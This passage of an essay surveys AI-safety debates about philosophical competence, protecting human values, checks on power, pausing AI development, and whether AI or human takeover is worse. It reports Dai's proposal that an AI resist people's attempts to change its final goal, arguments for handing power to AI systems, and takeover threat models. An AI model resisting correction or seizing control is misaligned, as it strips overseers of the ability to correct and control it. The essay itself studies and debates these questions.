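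Nothing like this has happened to any of Russell's problems. That seems to bear out Dai's worry in 2018 that AI would speed up easily checked work more than philosophy. His prediction about checkable work has clearly come true. It is harder to say whether philosophy has fallen behind, because we could miss progress in a field where answers are hard to check. If a model had written a correct solution to the problem of free will in the same month, philosophers would have seen one more clever essay, and many would have rejected one of its premises. In *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, Dellsen, Lawler and Norton distinguish more generally between whether we have made progress and whether we can tell.

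For Dai's purposes, though, the two failures are almost equally bad, because a correct answer doesn't help people decide what to do with new powers if nobody can distinguish it from many plausible wrong ones.

Models may be easier to improve at other hard-to-check subjects than at philosophy. Carlsmith's example is forecasting. Developers can't yet grade a prediction about 2040, but they can train a model on short-term predictions and grade those. Ethics has no comparable short-term questions whose answers can be checked later.

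### Whether we would recognise superhuman philosophy

In 2026 Forethought interviewed Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, partly about whether people could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy. His answer relies partly on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. He also thinks there may be a level of competence at which the truth of some moral theories becomes clear, as the truth of evolution does to someone who knows enough biology.

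The interview also covered the danger that people will reject moral conclusions that seem weird to them and so settle for something mediocre. This fear has some historical support. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men but never published it. A panel of respectable judges at the time might well have judged it the work of a corrupted mind. Grading only the reasoning, and not the conclusion, would avoid some of this, but the order and framing experiments suggest that philosophers can't always keep irrelevant influences out of their judgements.

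In June 2026, Forethought interviewed Dai about whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay worried that if AI overtakes people in most areas while its philosophy remains poor or distorted, it will be too late to stop. The commenter later saw one narrow way out: the systems themselves might realise that they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from it. Human experts are not an encouraging precedent, because in the 2015 experiments, philosophers who said they had a stable opinion were swayed by order and framing as much as other philosophers.

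## Proposals for keeping human values sound, and objections to them

If confident philosophers can't tell when wording has swayed them, people may have to protect their values before anyone agrees on how to do philosophy well. Most proposals are therefore meant to improve the conditions in which people think, or to reduce how much depends on any one person's thinking.

### Reflection in a safe simulation

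Dai's 2018 proposal would make AI answer to idealised humans who do not yet exist. They would be uploaded minds living together in a familiar, supportive virtual world, where outsiders could not manipulate them and they would encounter nothing new before they were ready. The AI would take as its final goal whatever this group would conclude after reflecting for as long as its members wanted. This mainly protects against novelty and persuasion. Unlike a restored copy of an earlier self, which lacks what the person has learned since, the group could go on learning.

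Running such a simulation would take far too much computing power, so Dai proposed that developers tell the AI it can, for now, learn about the group's likely conclusions from actual people. The AI would treat what those people say as evidence rather than as the final authority. If they became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out the group's conclusions without them. One reader suggested using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to the results of calculations it has not finished. It would predict what the simulated group would say and update its predictions using information from actual people.

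Dai did not want the AI to wait until people started contradicting one another, because they might all go wrong in the same direction. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently agrees with the idealised group 70 per cent of the time, the majority will agree with the group more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the same propaganda has misled everyone, the majority will agree with it only about 90 per cent of the time, however many people are asked.

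Shah trusted people who were in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from a distance, citing Hitchens's experience of waterboarding as an example. Christiano and Dai answered that the simulated people could choose to have any experience they thought necessary, and Shah withdrew the objection. Part of the objection still holds, because the simulated people might prefer to avoid a painful experience even when it would improve a decision about somebody else.

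If reflection led them to selfish values, they might also ask the AI to improve their own lives rather than the lives of the people outside. Guessing that they were in a simulation could change their decisions too.

The result also depends on whom developers idealise and how. Another reader pointed out that an inaccurate model of a person might make worse decisions than the original, or stay sane for only an hour. He hoped that reasonably good models could help build better ones. Even with better models, however, developers would still have to decide whom to include, and a fanatic might keep fanatical values after being idealised.

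Dai wrote that the AI in this scheme should also resist any attempt by actual people to change its final goal, since they might already be corrupt in a way it cannot detect. But if the developers had described the simulated group badly, the AI would resist their attempts to correct the mistake too. The scheme therefore makes sense only for developers who trust their design more than their own future judgement.

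### Separating reflection from competition

Christiano would leave reflection to living people and protect the conditions for it. In a 2021 essay, he distinguished deliberation (learning, talking and working out what one wants) from competition (such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars). Competition pushes people to adopt whatever beliefs spread best and to rely on whichever AI is available first. Rivals could agree to stop competing while they deliberate, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, because growth could give one side an advantage later.

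Christiano's alternative is to let AIs compete on people's behalf. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an aligned AI that earns money, keeps its owner safe and gains influence. Alice and Bob can then think at their own pace and tell their AIs how to use the influence once they know what they want. Christiano expects that many people would meanwhile go on living recognisable lives, changing themselves one trait at a time and not rushing to become much smarter just because they could. This would reduce the danger from novelty and give people a chance to notice slow drift in their values.

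He estimated that delaying the settlement of space would lose about a billionth of its value per year, so a thousand years of reflection would lose about a millionth. But he guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by about 20 per cent. Half of that loss would come from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, mainly because AI might let people make a poor view permanent. He therefore favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment. For example, a law might stop people from ordering an AI never to let them change their religion.

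Christiano saw persuasion as a weak point. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each could gain by misleading the other, and each has a reason to become smarter first. If they separate, they stop learning from each other, and one may come back hostile. They also have less reason to compromise once they can see whose AI is winning. Christiano suggested that they could agree early on to treat each other well, or agree not to look at the result until they have settled.

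Competition also does some good, because a community that reasons badly usually loses ground to others. If an AI protects that community's share of the world's resources, the community can stay wrong for ever. Christiano found this scary but still favoured separating reasoning from competition.

Dai suspected that people deliberate as well as they do only because of competition. He believed that current standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to live better. Without such pressure, he thought, these standards might drift at random, as clothing fashions do. He guessed that bad deliberation would destroy well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano replied that there was little evidence of widespread, permanent backsliding. Dai had no direct evidence of it, only recent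 examples of decline, such as people he knew becoming certain that an American election had been stolen. A few years of decline are compatible with either view, so both men's estimates are little more than guesses.

### Morality as a contest for status

In another 2021 essay, Dai explained why human morality scares him. Plans for protected reflection assume that people suspect they are wrong about morality and want to find out. He thinks this is true of moral philosophers and some alignment researchers but of few other people. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, he argued that most people adopt the moral beliefs that earn respect in their group and then compete to take those beliefs further.

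One of Dai's examples is filial piety in China. It became more and more extreme, until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. Dai noted that such a change feels like moral progress to those taking part.

If he is right, the contest would continue inside a shelter for reflection, because people would bring their rivals and admirers with them. Aligned AI might even intensify the contest. Dai asked what would happen if people said they wanted an AI to make them more moral, but partly meant that they wanted fewer doubts about their current beliefs. An AI that tries to do what its user wants might just remove the doubts.

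Storr's evidence supports a weaker conclusion. He cites a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous, to show that people want credit for good deeds. But someone who gives a kidney to a brother usually can't do it anonymously. Storr also thinks the desire for status is useful, since it encourages rich people to pay for libraries and scholarships. So a belief may still be good even if it spread because it earned respect.

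One reader replied that moral philosophers compete for status too, in a group that happens to admire careful argument. The reader thought that people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that public morality is mostly pretence. If so, an AI that learned what people really wanted could ignore the competition for status and give each person a private world, as separate from everyone else's as they liked, with bargaining to settle any conflicts.

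Much would depend on the bargaining rule. The Nash rule picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains. Suppose halving one man's gain would raise the gain of each person who hates him by 1 per cent. Seventy such people would be enough to outweigh him, because 1.01⁷⁰ × 0.5 is slightly more than 1. The reader preferred the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum possible gain and makes that fraction as large as possible. This protects the hated man better, because his enemies cannot outweigh him by numbers alone. The reader later proposed adding a preliminary round of bargaining that would ignore what people wanted to happen to others.

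Dai pointed out that people might still fill their private worlds with low-status artificial people to lord it over. The reader agreed that this could be bad but thought it much better than extinction. Dai also noticed that anyone bargaining would gain by lying about which outcomes they considered worse than death. If enough people did this, they might rule out every possible agreement. The idea that values are mostly genetic is also doubtful, because many Germans who learned anti-Semitism under the Nazis kept it for the rest of their lives.

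Another participant in these discussions thought that extreme morality arises when one part of a person takes control of the rest, and that people driven less by fear would drift less. Dai answered that people caught up in extreme morality often feel no inner conflict. The participant replied that a dictator could likewise claim his country has no internal conflict by pointing to the crowds cheering at his parades. Both views can explain a fanatic who feels no conflict, so such cases don't favour either one.

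### Checks on people with power

One advantage of dividing power and holding people to account is that nobody needs to know which values are correct. Brazilian mayors stole less when voters could still remove them, and diplomats in New York mostly stopped parking illegally once the city could take their number plates. These checks restrain conduct but don't necessarily improve anyone's values, and they fail once a ruler no longer depends on the people who enforce them. A ruler with an army of robots would not have to worry about soldiers refusing an order.

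Checks would therefore have to be in place before anyone gained that much power. They might also make AI itself less dangerous. If no winner could take control of everything, companies and governments would have less reason to race, and a misaligned AI would find it harder to recruit ambitious people by offering them power.

A more elaborate check would keep the people who think about values from benefiting from their conclusions. One reader suggested appointing 20 groups of philosophers, choosing one group at random afterwards and acting on its conclusions only after 30 years. Someone who bribed one group would have a one in twenty chance of influencing the outcome. But the lottery would not protect against a mistake that all 20 groups shared, and someone would still have to choose the philosophers.

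Choosing better people for powerful positions would also help. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus hopes that understanding what makes people bad would make it easier to spot them and keep them from power, and perhaps to stop others from becoming like them. Even an imperfect test could be useful. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are dangerous, and a test rejects 4 of them along with 19 of the others. Only one of the 77 who pass is dangerous, so the risk of picking a dangerous candidate at random falls from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

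Such a test would miss people whose values deteriorate only after years in power. People who seize power would never take it, so it is better suited to choosing whom to appoint or enhance than to preventing coups.

Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AI systems to be more cautious and more humble about moral questions. The systems would learn from them to consider whether humanity was ready for a new technology before providing it. Dai objected that such supervisors would hold a lot of power, which might corrupt them. Shah agreed this could be a problem but wasn't sure it was fatal. Christiano added that well-trained supervisors might help produce an AI that tries to help its users, but could not replace those users, who would still have their own weaknesses.

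For users, he suggested developing AI that is better at helping people work out what they want, and setting safer defaults for technologies that could manipulate them. An AI adviser could also warn people how a choice might change them. For example, it could tell someone offered a powerful job how the values of previous holders had shifted. This would be useful because people seem to underestimate how much they will change.

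However, people tend to prefer flattering advisers, and warning someone about their future values can influence those values. Requiring the adviser to use only accurate information would limit the damage, as it did in the experiments on conspiracy theories. But there are no records of anyone controlling every government, so even an accurate adviser could give the country doctor little help in predicting what that power would do to her.

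### Giving power to AI systems

Dai also suggested transferring power from people who are probably unsafe to AI systems designed for safety from the start. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls humans selfish, close-minded and incompetent, and argues that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. People might end up with more effective control over their situation if the AI handled complicated problems better than they could.

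Davidson compared two disasters: a human using AI to take over the world, and AI taking over by itself. He expects AI to have better values than humans on average, partly because evolution often rewarded human selfishness, as ordinary life still does, whereas developers can watch an AI closely during training and try to reward only good behaviour. But the average matters less than the character of the people or systems that seize power. Suppose, for example, that values could be scored on a single scale, that the scores followed a bell curve, and that anyone scoring below −1 would seize power.

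| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share that would seize power | Average score of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |

The AI systems are better on average, but the ones that seize power are worse, because we are less certain what AI values will be like. Davidson thinks this picture is too simple. Whether a system takes over depends more on how willing it is to cooperate and obey the law than on its long-term goals. Developers might give an AI good goals but fail to make it accept limits on its power. If taking over were unrelated to the scores, those that took over would still average 0 and 1.

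He also expects humans who seize power to be unusually narcissistic or psychopathic, and people are more likely than AI to act out of sadism or revenge. But like Herd, he thinks a ruler who already has everything may have less reason to mistreat others. AI might also make fewer catastrophic mistakes, but a human who followed its advice could avoid them too.

Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. His main worry about this view is that future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks, such as writing software. That could give them drives to finish work and avoid waste, which might leave little that people value if such a system controlled the future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's note replied that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better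 in expectation. Neither side has evidence from systems or people with that much power, so there is reason to worry about both kinds of takeover.

Shah thought it would be very hard to build safe AI without relying on people to say what good behaviour is, and pointed out that thousands of years of effort had produced little agreement about that. Evolution may have made the problem worse, since it favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not their moral beliefs were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply this kind of argument to AI and favour a moral parliament, in which several moral views influence each decision, roughly in proportion to how plausible they seem. This reduces the damage from any one mistaken view.

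Dai's preferred approach was to work out what it means to do philosophy well and build an AI that can do it, so that the AI could find out what is good without copying human opinions. He thought that thousands of years of human thought were a tiny fraction of the thinking that might eventually be possible, so past failure was not a strong reason to give up. But he doubted that anyone would manage it before unsafe AI arrived.

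A more modest proposal is to give AI less to decide. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that even minor flaws matter greatly in a system that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can, but that developers need not build such systems. An AI that helps with research within strict limits could share some human flaws without causing a disaster. But unsafe people would still decide what the research is for.

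### Whether to pause

Dai doubts that humanity can solve these problems in time without a pause in AI development, probably one lasting several decades. He thinks defending people against AI persuasion may first require an understanding of good philosophical method. He expects that to take decades at least, judging by comparable fields such as the study of whether moral claims can be true. He also fears that a movement to solve these problems quickly would attract people whose careers depended on believing in their own solutions, and who would then resist a pause.

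Others would rather delay a pause until AI can help. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion guessed that a pause at that point might do ten times as much good as an earlier one. Dai answered that there could be more than one pause, and that an early one would create institutions and a precedent for the next. He also worried that by the time of a later pause, AI would be much better at science and manipulation than at philosophy.

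The right time depends largely on how much AI speeds up philosophical work. If a problem needs 50 years at the present pace, AI that makes philosophers ten times faster would shorten the wait to 5 years, but AI that makes them only a quarter faster would shorten it to 40. Dai himself noted, in favour of waiting, that AI might speed up philosophy more than science because philosophers do not have to wait for experimental results.

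Shah thought that researchers could improve safety alongside AI's abilities and leave some problems to the future. Dai agreed that this might make sense but wanted people to at least acknowledge the problem. Christiano expected AI to eventually do far more of this work than people can, but warned that a lot of damage could happen before then. Leaving a question to wiser successors is reasonable if they can still change the answer, but much riskier if the decision is hard to reverse or affects the successors' own values.

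Another critic thought that Dai's philosophical programme was too broad for anyone to make progress on, and that people might then use the lack of a solution to justify measures with large downsides, such as a pause. The critic suggested that a mixture of philosophy and politics, including deals between people with different values, might secure 80 to 90 per cent of what the future could offer without resolving every disagreement. Someone else replied that narrowing the question too early would push researchers back towards the methods they wanted to replace, and asked whether even one full-time researcher was too many. The critic did not object to some research, so the two disagreed more about whether the problem could justify a pause. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether a good future requires philosophers to agree or whether well-designed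 institutions would be enough.

Some readers doubted that a pause of any achievable length would help, because people have tried for centuries to make agents act faithfully for those they represent, and a few more decades might not be enough. Dai was asked what he would do with a billion dollars' worth of AI labour if no pause were possible. He said he would ask a trustworthy AI strategist what questions he should be asking, since AI's skill at high-level strategy might matter even more than its skill at philosophy. He expected it would then be hard to get leaders and the public to trust the answers.
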